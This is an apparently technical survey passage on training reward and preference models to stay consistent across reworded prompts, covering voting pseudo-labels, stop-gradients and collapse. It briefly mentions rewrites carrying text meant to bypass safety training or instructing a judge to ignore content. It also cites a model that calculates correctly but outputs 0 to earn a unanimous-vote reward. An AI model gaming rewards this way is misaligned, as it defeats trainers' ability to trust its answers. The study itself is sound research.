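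Prompt templates are more controlled. A template is a fixed frame with a slot for the input, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by the review. The input keeps its wording, and a person can check each template once rather than every rewritten example. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati et al., 2025) used 4 to 15 templates per dataset. Templates suit tasks with a standard question but are less useful for open-ended requests to a chatbot, where the whole prompt is different each time.

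Misspellings and synonyms make smaller changes. People can usually read through a typing error, so it shouldn't change which response they prefer unless the prompt asks for the spelling to be corrected. A synonym can change the tone or narrow the meaning. Hejabi and colleagues describe an earlier method, Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning, that used synonyms, paraphrases and oronyms (phrases that sound alike but have different words). Unlike PACMR-DPO's outer objective, it also trained on correct answers for both the original and the rewritten prompt.

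Inserting a cue, such as a user's mistaken opinion or text meant to bypass a model's safety training, changes the prompt's meaning. A developer who applies the equal-preference condition here has decided that the model should ignore the cue and give the same answer.

### How much reward models change their judgements

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of rewrite. Each test item has a better and a worse response, and accuracy is the percentage of items on which the model scores the better one higher. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models before and after five of the rewrites. The starting figures differ between rows because some rewrites apply only to part of the benchmark.

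| Rewrite | Text that changes | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written paraphrase | Prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Back-translation through Spanish, five rounds | Prompt and responses | 90 → 75 | 88 → 74 | 92 → 79 |
| Typing errors from nearby keys | Prompt and responses | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
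| One word deleted from each text | Prompt and responses | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Better response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt only | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |

A fall of 16 points means the model reversed a correct judgement on at least 16% of the pairs. This is far more than the 5.9% of confident TL;DR judgements that reversed when Qu and colleagues rewrote only the prompt. The comparison is loose because the models, data and number of translation rounds differ, but it fits their concern that rewriting responses would disturb the preference.

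The table also shows that how much a model's judgement changes is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Deleting a word can change what a sentence says, yet it lowered these models' scores by only one to three points. Paraphrasing, which should preserve the meaning, lowered them by eight to 16.

Two newer studies reworded only the prompt. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge the same trajectory against differently worded instructions. On one of its inconsistency measures, where lower is better, GPT-5.1 scored 0.153 when the rewrite replaced words, 0.204 when it restructured the sentence and 0.300 when it shifted between describing an action and describing its goal. RR-4B, a small dedicated reward model, scored 0.034 on word replacement. The paper also notes that a model's scores can be stable across paraphrases but still systematically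 inaccurate.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), by contrast, detected no statistically reliable difference between 262 original prompts and their paraphrases in how often four models put a living subject first. The prompts were dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Individual choices could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average, which matters because consistency training works on individual examples.

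### Training a reward model to agree across paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. For each prompt x with a response y and a human score s, they generated a paraphrased response ỹ and minimised

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where R is the reward model's score and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the consistency term. They compared this model with one trained only on the original responses and another that treated the paraphrases as extra labelled examples.

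The consistency term reduced the accuracy lost to rewriting in all four categories of the benchmark. In ordinary chat the loss fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, and in a harder set of chats it fell from 16.6 to 8.7. Using the paraphrases as extra examples helped less, leaving losses of 12.2 and 12.9 points. The consistency term also helped with rewrites that the model had never trained on, such as inserted text.

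Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the original inputs, which fell by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. Accuracy on the rewritten inputs rose by three to four points in three categories but fell from 75.3% to 73.1% on safety. For the harder chats, the accuracy loss on paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.4. Even so, when each reward model picked the best of 64 candidate answers, a language-model judge preferred the consistency-trained model's picks, which won up to 59% of comparisons across the settings tested.

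This supports using consistency alongside human scores, which kept the model anchored throughout training. It is weaker evidence for the PACMR-DPO rewrite, because Wu and colleagues changed the responses, not the prompts. They report in a footnote, without figures, that paraphrasing prompts did worse in preliminary experiments. Whether it is better to paraphrase prompts or responses may depend on the model. A reward model can score a paraphrased response without assigning a probability to its exact words, but DPO has to assign one.

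### How often paraphrases go wrong

Good language models seem to make few gross errors when they paraphrase. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) had GPT-4.1 reword 400 responses with as little overlap as possible. A manual check of 40 found one invalid paraphrase, and GPT-5 mini flagged nine of all 400 (2.25%) as potentially invalid. One error in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, and the automatic check may miss errors. The rate for prompts could also differ, since these were responses.

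Even a few faulty rewrites can matter because each one, like a flipped label in DPO, produces a larger update than a sound rewrite. If a model predicts the correct response with probability 0.9 in every view and 2.25% of the rewrites reverse the true preference, those rewrites account for about 17% of the total update weight. The real share may be smaller, because many rewrites that change the prompt's meaning would not reverse the preference.

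Human annotators raise more objections when the task is stricter. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for specific kinds of rewrite, such as changing only the prepositions or making the style more formal. Annotators judged whether 4,452 rewrites followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. Quality varied among rewrites of the same sentence, and Chataigner and colleagues concluded that developers need to filter them.

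The annotators often disagreed about synonyms. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.225 for GPT-4o's synonym rewrites and 0.161 for DeepSeek's, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for formal style. With agreement this low, a developer can't rely on one annotator to decide which rewrites are acceptable. The low figures don't show that most synonyms changed the meaning, because most disputes across the different kinds of rewrite were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

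Automatic filters can also accept rewrites that change the meaning. Wu and colleagues required back-translations to have a similarity score of at least 0.7 with the original, but two prompts that differ only by "not" share nearly all their words and may score well above that. *SPARTA* (2025) found that language models often approved paraphrases that had drifted too far from the original, some so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. It improved the checks by giving the judging model better instructions and removing paraphrases that were too distant in meaning.

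When no candidate passes, Chataigner and colleagues keep the original sentence, which is sensible in a test of how models respond to rewording. In consistency training it would be better to drop the pair, since there is no disagreement to correct when the two prompts are identical. For PACMR-DPO, the most informative check would be to show annotators both responses under the rewritten prompt and ask which is better. A few hundred such judgements would estimate how often rewriting the prompt reverses the preference, without labelling the whole dataset.

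## Pseudo-labels: where the target comes from

PACMR-DPO's target is the response that the model favours in a single judgement under the original prompt. This takes little compute, but if the judgement is wrong, the wrong response becomes the target for the rewritten prompt. Other methods use more judgements or keep more of the information in each one.

| Source of the target | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
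|---|---|---|---|
| Hard choice | The prediction on the original prompt | The favoured response | A slight preference becomes a certain one |
| Soft target | The prediction on the original prompt | The predicted probability | A wrong probability stays as it is |
| Vote | Predictions on several wordings | The majority's choice | Errors common to most wordings survive |
| Swapped votes | Separate votes on two wordings | Each vote labels the other wording | Two votes can share an error |
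| Model versions | Predictions from different points in training | A combined or softened label | A persistent error looks reliable |

### The winner or the probability

A soft target is the full predicted probability on the original prompt, p = σ(u). The loss on the rewritten view is then

−p log σ(u′) − (1 − p) log σ(−u′)

The slope of the loss with respect to u′ is σ(u′) − p, which is zero when the two views agree. With a hard label for the first response, the slope is σ(u′) − 1, which is never zero.

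In the earlier example, u = 0.8 and u′ = 0.3, so the probabilities are 0.690 and 0.574. The slope is −0.116 with the soft target and −0.426 with the hard label, almost four times as steep.

Whether the soft target or the hard label is better depends on how accurate the model's prediction on the original prompt is. If the model predicts a 0.69 probability that people prefer the first response, and 69% of people would, the soft target of 0.69 is exactly right and the hard label of 1 trains the model to be overconfident. If 90% would, the hard label moves the prediction on the rewritten prompt in a useful direction, while the soft target keeps it at 0.69. Neither target helps when the original prediction favours the wrong response.

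With several wordings, a developer can train each one on the soft predictions of the others. An earlier method called swarm distillation does this. Hejabi and colleagues prove that, if the target predictions are constants, it amounts to training every wording towards the average prediction:

Σ wᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ p) = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + a constant

Here qᵢ is the prediction on wording i, wᵢ is its weight, q̄ is the weighted average, p is now the prediction being trained, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average includes predictions on wordings that the model handles badly, which is a reason to consider a vote instead.

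### Three rewrites, two votes to one

Suppose a model gives the first response a probability of 0.65 under one rewrite, 0.60 under another and 0.10 under a third. The majority vote is two to one for the first response. Using the majority choice as a hard label for all three rewrites gives losses of 0.43, 0.51 and 2.30, and the third rewrite receives 55% of the total update weight. But the average probability is 0.45, so an averaged soft target slightly favours the second response.

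The disagreement arises because a vote lets two mild preferences outweigh one strong one. This is useful if the rewrite that produced the strong preference lost an important word, and harmful if the other two did.

A vote improves on a single judgement only to the extent that the wordings produce different errors. If the model is right 70% of the time under each of three rewrites, and its errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

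0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If each judgement is right 70% of the time, a majority vote over three independent rewrites is right about 78% of the time, and a vote over fifteen is right about 95% of the time. Suppose, though, that on 80% of pairs the model's judgement is the same under every rewrite, because it depends on something that rewording doesn't change, such as the length of the responses. Only the other 20% benefit from voting. Three votes are then right 71.7% of the time and fifteen votes 75%. Using fifteen rewrites instead of three takes five times as much computing and improves accuracy by about three percentage points.

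Preference pairs have a further disadvantage because they have only two outcomes, so every wrong vote goes to the same one and the right one needs more than half the votes to win. When a question has many possible answers, wrong votes tend to scatter, and the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues' method, Flip-Flop Consistency, chooses pseudo-labels by a vote over prompt templates. For each example, the model scores every possible answer under each template by the average log-probability of its tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). The highest-scoring answer is that template's vote. An answer becomes the pseudo-label only if it wins more than half of the votes; otherwise the example contributes nothing.

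The consensus loss trains the model to give the majority answer c under every template:

(1/V) Σ −log π(c | xᵥ)

V is the number of templates and xᵥ is the example written in template v. This raises the probability of the same answer in every template, but it doesn't compare the predictions with one another.

For the second loss term, the method takes the templates that voted for c, selects those with the largest margin over the next-best answer, and averages their predictions. It then penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each remaining template's prediction and this average. The penalty is stronger when the remaining templates give c a much lower probability than the selected ones. A smaller term draws the selected templates' predictions towards one another. If all the templates already agree by a wide enough margin, the method adds only this smaller term to the consensus loss.

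The experiments covered 11 classification datasets in four kinds of task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the best continuation of a text, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The table shows average changes, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open three-billion-parameter model. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

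| Training method | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Consensus loss alone | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency (both terms) | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The vote accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the more elaborate second term adds about half a point of F1. Flip-Flop Consistency had similar effects on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raising agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98. When Hejabi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 improved in 74 of 80 combinations.

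They also checked the untrained Qwen model's votes against the correct answers. A majority existed for 93.9% of 7,851 validation examples, and the majority answers had an average F1 of 59.5. Agreement was a poor guide to quality. On WiC, the word-sense dataset, 99.6% of examples had a majority, but the majority answers had an F1 of 1.20. The vote almost never identified a matching sense, which produces a very low F1 even if half the answers are right. Training on these labels raised agreement on WiC from 85.00% to 87.01% and lowered F1 from 11.45 to 9.99. With the Llama model, agreement rose by 5.6 points and F1 fell by the same amount.

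A model trained on poor initial votes could still improve a lot. On HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings, the initial votes had an F1 of 37.83, but training raised the model's F1 from 35.43 to 70.28. Perhaps the wrong votes were scattered across the three wrong endings, and the model learned something general about the task from the right ones.

These results depended partly on labels. Hejabi and colleagues chose settings separately for each dataset and used labelled validation examples to decide which saved version of the model to keep. For StoryCloze, a story-ending dataset, they had 1,000 labelled validation examples and only 871 unlabelled training examples. A developer without labels could not use this method to decide when to stop training, and on a dataset like WiC would see only that agreement was rising.

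### One wording labels the other

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics questions without using the correct answers. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, reworded each question. The model in training then produced eight solutions to the original and eight to the rewrite. The most common final answer to the rewrite served as the label for solutions to the original, and vice versa.

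A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the other wording's vote and 0 if it doesn't. Training then uses reinforcement learning with the relative reward

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose five solutions to the original prompt give 12 and three give 15, while the majority answer to the rewrite is 15. The three solutions that give 15 receive a relative reward of about +1.29, and the other five about −0.77. Ordinary voting would have rewarded 12, the majority answer to the original. Swapping the votes makes it harder for a mistake on one wording to reinforce itself, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Training pushes the model's answers to the original towards 15 and, if any solutions to the rewrite give 12, pushes its answers to the rewrite towards 12.

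The next table gives the percentage of test questions that Qwen3-8B-Base answered correctly after training on 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH500 contains harder problems.

| Training signal | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4 | 27.82 |
| Votes on the original questions | 79.8 | 89.76 |
| Ordinary votes, original and rewritten questions combined | 80.2 | 93.48 |
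| Swapped votes | 81.2 | 93.70 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.26 |

On GSM8K, almost all of the gain over ordinary voting came from adding the rewritten questions. Swapping the votes added only 0.22 points on GSM8K and one point on MATH500, or five of its 500 questions. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the swap raised the MATH500 score by 2.2 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 1.1. The higher GSM8K score without correct answers is less surprising because the training questions came from a different dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is easy enough for self-generated labels to bring out abilities the model already had.

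The swapped-vote method did less well in a later comparison, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Across five models and six benchmarks, the method beat ordinary voting in two of the 30 combinations and did worse in 23. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained each model on the test questions without their answers, often using very small sets, and scored the final checkpoint rather than the best one. The method may need a larger and more varied set of questions.

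### When the majority is wrong

Wang and colleagues also analysed why majority votes fail. Their votes come from repeated answers to a single prompt, and the theory assumes that these answers are independent and that the prompt has only two possible answers. A vote can then be wrong either because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because it usually gives the right one but most of the sampled answers happened to be wrong.

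Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V now be the probability that the sampled majority differs from that most probable answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is

B + (1 − 2B)V

More votes reduce V. If ρ is the probability that a single answer is right and m is the number of votes, V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). The error therefore shrinks towards 0 when B is 0, but when B is 1 the error is 1 − V, which grows towards 1. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, the majority of fifteen votes is right about 79% of the time, compared with about 21% if the model is right 40% of the time.

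A majority vote over rewordings can correct an error caused by the original wording, as long as most other wordings do not mislead the model. Repeated samples of the original prompt cannot do this. If an error appears under most wordings, it remains after the vote, and adding more rewrites makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Training on a wrong pseudo-label can strengthen the error, which is called confirmation bias. Suppose people prefer the second response, but the model gives the first a 0.62 probability of being preferred. The pseudo-label favours the first, so training raises its probability under the rewritten prompt. The model uses the same parameters for both prompts, so the probability under the original will probably rise too, perhaps to 0.66. The next pseudo-label for this pair is still wrong, but its higher probability makes it look more trustworthy. PACMR-DPO limits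 this loop because its pseudo-labels affect only how much each human label counts in training.

Wang and colleagues recorded the full process with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The model's accuracy started at 0.8% and fell to zero during training. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed near zero, while the share of answers that matched the majority rose towards 100%.

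Their own method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it also collapsed in this one. A close vote can indicate an unlucky sample, but a decisive vote looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

A model can calculate the right answer and still learn to give a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues show a solution in which a model trained on ordinary votes correctly works out 109 + 33 = 142, then gives 0 as its final answer. If every solution ends in 0, the vote is unanimous and every solution earns the full reward.

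### Agreement across training time

Pseudo-labels can also come from earlier versions of the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a second version of their method, where a teacher model supplies the votes. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the trained model's weights, so a sudden shift towards a convenient wrong answer affects the labels only gradually.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 mathematics questions. The version with swapped votes, which had been stable on MATH, collapsed during training, while the slow teacher remained stable. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the GSM8K score was 64.06% with ordinary votes, 75.89% with swapped votes and 91.89% with the slow teacher. Combining rewording with the slow teacher gave 90.45%. The researchers suggest that swapped votes were stable on MATH because its questions allow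 more varied rewrites. But the current model still produces both votes in the swapped version, so training can push both towards the same wrong answer.

Agreement between versions can also set a soft label. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied models that write responses, rank them and then train on their own rankings with DPO. For each prompt, the current model and its predecessor both rank five responses by reward. These form ten pairs, and if the two models order eight of them the same way, the consistency rate C is 0.8. The training loss on the best and worst responses is

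C × (DPO loss with the current ranking) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the ranking reversed)

This is DPO with a soft label of C, so the reward gap that minimizes the loss is finite, about 1.39 when C = 0.8. The soft label is meant to reduce learning from responses of similar quality, which successive models tend to rank differently. However, the algorithm averages C over all prompts, so it softens obvious and doubtful preferences equally.

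CREAM mainly kept self-training from making the model worse. After two rounds without it, Llama-2's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 49.35% to 40.08%. With CREAM, it rose to 50.51%. Replacing the consistency rate C with a hand-picked constant still gave 49.95%, so softening the labels provided most of the protection even without C. Training with an external reward model and the benchmarks' correct answers reached 59.35%. For Llama-3, the last two CREAM models had a consistency rate of 0.92 but ranked at most 70% of response pairs correctly, so they shared many of the same mistakes.

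*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies agreement over time directly to preference pairs. The model writes a critique of two responses and then chooses one. It judges each pair eight times, and each choice is scored as −1 or +1. The method adds the average of these scores to the average of the pair's past pseudo-labels. The sign of the sum is the new pseudo-label, and a pair whose sum is zero gets no label. For example, if the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the new label is +1, even though most of the current judgements favoured the other response.

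Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9% across five preference benchmarks before training, 71.7% after training with ordinary votes, and 72.2% when the votes included past labels. Adding a small reward for critiques that resembled the model's other critiques raised the average to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels.

This memory steadies the labels but also preserves early mistakes. If a pair has received the label +1 in every round so far, its past average is +1, and even a unanimous vote of −1 can only cancel it. A pair that the model misjudged from the start would therefore go at least one round without a label before its label could change. Rewording the prompt might expose such an error sooner if the misjudgement depended on the original wording, but ConsistRM compares only judgements of the same prompt.

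## Stop-gradient: which prediction is allowed to change

When a model supplies its own target, training can change the target as well as the prediction meant to match it. A model that predicts 0.69 under the original prompt and 0.57 under the rewrite can reach agreement by raising the lower prediction, lowering the higher one, or both. A stop-gradient on the original prediction prevents training from lowering it directly, because the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

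### Both views learn, or only one

Suppose a developer penalises the squared difference between the two predictions, (σ(u) − σ(u′))², with u = 0.8 under the original prompt and u′ = 0.3 under the rewrite. The slopes of this loss are

for u: 2(σ(u) − σ(u′)) × σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 0.049

for u′: −2(σ(u) − σ(u′)) × σ(u′)(1 − σ(u′)) = −0.056

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the confident view's gap falls and the weak one's rises. If the two gaps could move independently, many small steps would bring both to about 0.56, which is a probability of 0.64. With a stop-gradient on the original, the slope for u is zero, so only u′ moves, and it rises to 0.8.

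The prediction on the original prompt is usually the safer target, because a bad translation can spoil only the prediction on the rewrite. If training changes both predictions, the spoiled one pulls the sound one towards it. The drawback of the stop-gradient is that when the original wording misleads the model, the prediction on the rewrite can't correct the prediction on the original.

In a real model, the same weights produce both gaps, so changing one also changes the other. If an update aimed at one gap moves the other by 90% as much, a step of unit size with the stop-gradient raises u′ by 0.056 and u by 0.051. Without the stop-gradient, the same step raises u′ by 0.012 and u by 0.001, and the distance between them shrinks about twice as fast. The stop-gradient removes the gradient through the original prediction, but that prediction still moves in the same direction as the prediction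 on the rewrite.

The choice matters more when the loss is the cross-entropy with a soft target p = σ(u). If gradients can flow through the target, the slope for u is −p(1 − p)u′, or −0.064 here. Gradient descent then raises u for the confident view further, because a more extreme target lowers the cross-entropy. This continues after the views agree: at u = u′ = 0.8, the slope for u is −0.171. With a stop-gradient, both slopes are zero when the views agree. Xie and colleagues used this kind of loss on film reviews, and their fixed copy of the weights prevented u from rising in this way.

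### A hard label has no gradient to stop

PACMR-DPO computes its pseudo-label from a fixed copy of the current weights, but using a copy makes little difference because the label's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The label is "first response" for every u above 0.405, where σ(u) reaches the threshold of 0.60, so moving u from 0.80 to 0.81 doesn't change the label. At the threshold, the label appears or disappears abruptly and has no gradient.

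The labels still change during training because the method recomputes them at each update of the weighting network. A pair gains or loses its label if its gap has crossed the threshold. The gradient used for each update does not account for these label changes.

Qu and colleagues also stop gradients at the inputs of the weighting network, where it matters much more. Under the initial rule, a labelled pair contributes σ(u) × (−log σ(u)), its weight times its DPO loss. For a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label, with u = −0.8, the weight is 0.31, the loss is 1.17 and the product is 0.36. If gradients also flowed through the weight, training could lower the product by moving the model further from the label. At u = −3, the loss rises to 3.05, but the weight falls to 0.05 and the product to 0.14. The slope at u = −0.8 would be +0.037, which pushes u down. With the weight held constant,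 the slope is −0.214, which pushes u up towards the label.

Without this stop-gradient, training would further lower the probability of any label to which the model gave less than about 0.37. This would help when the label was flipped, but it would reinforce the model's mistakes when the label was correct. Qu and colleagues report no experiment that removes either stop-gradient, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

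### Agreement without information

A model's predictions can be perfectly consistent across wordings but uninformative. In one form of collapse, u = 0 for every pair and every wording, so all predictions are 0.5 and the squared difference is zero. The pseudo-label loss then has no examples to average, since no prediction reaches 0.60.

DPO begins in this state because the model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every reward gap is zero. A consistency loss alone would never change the model. In PACMR-DPO, training on the labelled pairs has to create the first gaps. With β = 0.1, a pair gets a pseudo-label only after training has changed the ratio of its two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 58. Until then, the weighting network has nothing to learn from.

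The model can also collapse in the opposite way, by becoming certain of every judgement. If it always prefers the longer response, whatever the prompt, with a reward gap of 10 in both views of every pair, the pseudo-label loss is only 0.00005. A reward gap can't always favour whichever response comes first, because swapping the two responses reverses its sign.

A stop-gradient removes neither solution. When every prediction is 0.5, the target is also 0.5, so the gradient for the rewritten view is zero. When every gap is 10, the remaining slope is negligible and points towards even more confidence. The stop-gradient can only affect whether training reaches either solution, and most of what researchers know about that comes from work on images.

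### What image models showed

In 2020, many of the best methods for learning from unlabelled images used two altered views of each image. A network turned each view into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training made the two representations more similar. To prevent collapse, these methods also made the representations of different images less similar.

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement to push representations of different images apart. Its method, BYOL, trains one network to predict the representation that a second network gives to another view of the same image. The second network receives no gradients, and its weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's. Only the first network has a predictor, a small extra network on top. A simple classifier trained on the resulting representations reached 74.3% accuracy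 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The idea grew out of an odd result: a network trained to match the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network learned representations that supported 18.8% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for the random network's own. This suggested using the better network as the next target and repeating the process. The result does not carry over directly to preferences, because it relied on a classifier, later trained with true labels, to pick out what was useful in the representation, whereas a random preference used as a target is wrong half the time.

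Grill and colleagues suspected that the moving average and the predictor together prevented collapse, and the first version of their BYOL paper reported 0.3% accuracy without the moving average. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that the moving average was unnecessary. Their method, SimSiam, uses the same weights for both views and puts a stop-gradient on the target side. It reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs became constant and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the level of chance. In a revised version of the BYOL paper, Grill and colleagues also reported 66.9% without the moving average, after raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold.

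SimSiam also scored 0.1% without its predictor, so the stop-gradient was not enough by itself either. Chen and He show algebraically why this happens with their standard loss, which uses each view in turn as the target. With no predictor, the gradients of the loss's two halves add up to the gradient of a loss with no stop-gradient, apart from a constant factor. The same happens with the squared difference of two preference predictions. One term moves u with a slope of 0.049, the other moves u′ with a slope of −0.056, and together they give the gradient the developer would have had without a stop-gradient. To keep the effect of a stop-gradient with this loss, the developer has to keep the same view as the target throughout.

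It is less clear why the combination works. Grill and colleagues argue that if the predictor is always optimal, the loss measures how much about the target remains unknown given the trained network's representation. Discarding information can't reduce that uncertainty, so a constant representation should be unstable. Chen and He describe training as alternating between fitting the network to stored targets and refreshing those targets. They say this doesn't explain why collapse is prevented, but suggest that a randomly initialised network starts far from a constant output and that training can't easily reach one from there.

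A more recent paper, *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), studies a simplified model in which the representations of examples and of class labels are both learned. The model doesn't collapse if every example fits its class, but a small share of examples that can't be fitted consistently is enough to cause a slow collapse. Accuracy first rises, then falls as the classes drift together. In tests on small image datasets, accuracy on the training set fell while the training loss was still improving, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

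Adding a stop-gradient and a shared projection layer kept the classes apart. Yao and colleagues point out that the stop-gradient changes only the path that training takes. The loss is unchanged and still has the same collapsed solutions. Their demonstration is a single run of 200 passes over the data, and they warn that rare collapses remain possible, especially in longer runs. In preference training, flipped labels and faulty rewrites could have the same effect as the inconsistent examples, though they did not test language models.

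### What keeps a preference model from collapsing

The consistency losses for preferences lack SimSiam's predictor, so SimSiam's success is little evidence that they will avoid collapse. A closer comparison is mean teacher, an older image method that trains a classifier on labelled examples and also pulls its predictions towards those of a moving-average copy. Grill and colleagues found that a similar method collapsed when they removed the loss on labelled examples, even though they kept the moving-average target.

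In PACMR-DPO, the labels protect against every gap being held at zero. The language model learns only from labelled pairs, whose weights are never negative, so the weighting network can cancel a label's effect but can't train the model on the reverse of that label. To hold every gap at zero, it would have to cancel the effect of all the labels. The labels protect less against overconfidence, because the consistency loss favours larger gaps and the weights can help produce them.

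A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits large gaps between the two models and protects the model's general writing ability. It doesn't stop the gaps from shrinking to zero, because the penalty is zero when the model is identical to the reference. In a DPO setting, this form of collapse means that the model loses what it learned from preference training and writes as it did before.

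Frozen targets rule out collapse as long as they differ from one pair to the next. If the stored target for a pair is 0.69, an answer of 0.5 gives a squared difference of 0.036, and training can't reduce it by moving the target toward 0.5.

### Both views learning, with labels to hold them

In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) let a language model's predictions on both the original and the altered prompt change during training. The task was to identify the intent of a request to a voice assistant (such as setting an alarm) and its slots (such as the time and date). Small changes to a request could mislead a trained model. For example, it interpreted "give me more lite" as a request to turn up the lights, but "give mi moore lite" as a request to find an email contact called Mi Moore.

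They measured disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

The formula is symmetric in p and q, and the published objective has no stop-gradient. For the preference predictions of 0.69 and 0.57, the slopes would be 0.028 for u and −0.030 for u′, so the two predictions would move toward each other by similar amounts, much as they do with the squared difference.

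All versions of the model trained on correct answers to the original requests. Qiang and colleagues then added the divergence, correct answers to the rewritten requests, or both. The table shows how much each addition recovered of the performance that LLaMA-7B lost to rewriting on the MASSIVE dataset. The figure for intents comes first, followed by the figure for slots.

| Rewrite | Divergence only | Answers to rewrites only | Both |
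|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding words | 5% / 19% | 46% / 55% | 47% / 62% |
| Synonyms | 13% / 19% | 60% / 47% | 73% / 85% |
| Paraphrases | 9% / 6% | 31% / 45% | 57% / 60% |

Training for agreement without correct answers to the rewrites recovered at most a fifth of the loss. Adding it to training on those answers gained between 1 and 38 percentage points. In five of the six comparisons, using both with 3,000 to 6,000 rewrites did at least as well as training only on answers to about 50,000 rewrites.

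The divergence-only column is the column that resembles training without preference labels on the rewrites, and its results are discouraging. Qiang and colleagues report no version with one view held fixed, so the results don't show whether a stop-gradient would have done better. The weak result for paraphrases may instead come from averaging. A paraphrase can change the length of the output, so they compared the average prediction over all output positions, which discards information about which word belonged at which position.

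### Fresh, slow and frozen targets

A developer who holds the target constant within each step still has to decide how often to refresh it. Targets computed from the current weights immediately reflect the model's improvements, but also its mistakes. Training on those targets reinforces the mistakes, which is how confirmation bias builds up.

A moving average slows this down. At the start of BYOL's training, each step sets the averaged network's weights to 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the trained network's, so a sudden change in the trained network takes about 170 steps to get halfway into the target. For comparison, PACMR-DPO's training on TL;DR lasts about 2,900 steps. BYOL raises the 99.6% to 100% by the end of training, which freezes the target.

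Averaging targets can do more than delay their changes. Chen and He found that SimSiam's accuracy was 0.1% without its predictor, but averaging each image's target over successive views raised it to 55.0%. They also found that storing targets for 10 or 100 steps gave slightly better results than recomputing them at every step.

*Co-rewarding* reports similar evidence for language models. On DAPO-14k, training with swapped votes collapsed, while training with the slow teacher remained stable. Because a vote carries no gradient, this is evidence about how old a target should be, not about the stop-gradient.

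Frozen targets can't drift, but they never improve. Irpan and colleagues generate their target responses once, from the model's weights before consistency training, and Activation Consistency Training takes its targets from the same weights. Frozen targets suit a short run on a finished chatbot that already answers the plain question well. They would fail at the start of DPO, where the model is identical to the reference model and therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair. A developer who wants frozen preference targets has to train the model on labelled pairs first, then freeze a copy of it.

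## Confidence thresholds: which examples count

A frozen target can still be little better than a guess, so PACMR-DPO leaves out the pairs the model is least sure about under the original prompt. It keeps only those with σ(u) ≥ τ or σ(u) ≤ 1 − τ.

### The threshold as a reward gap

The same condition in terms of the gap is

|u| ≥ log(τ / (1 − τ))

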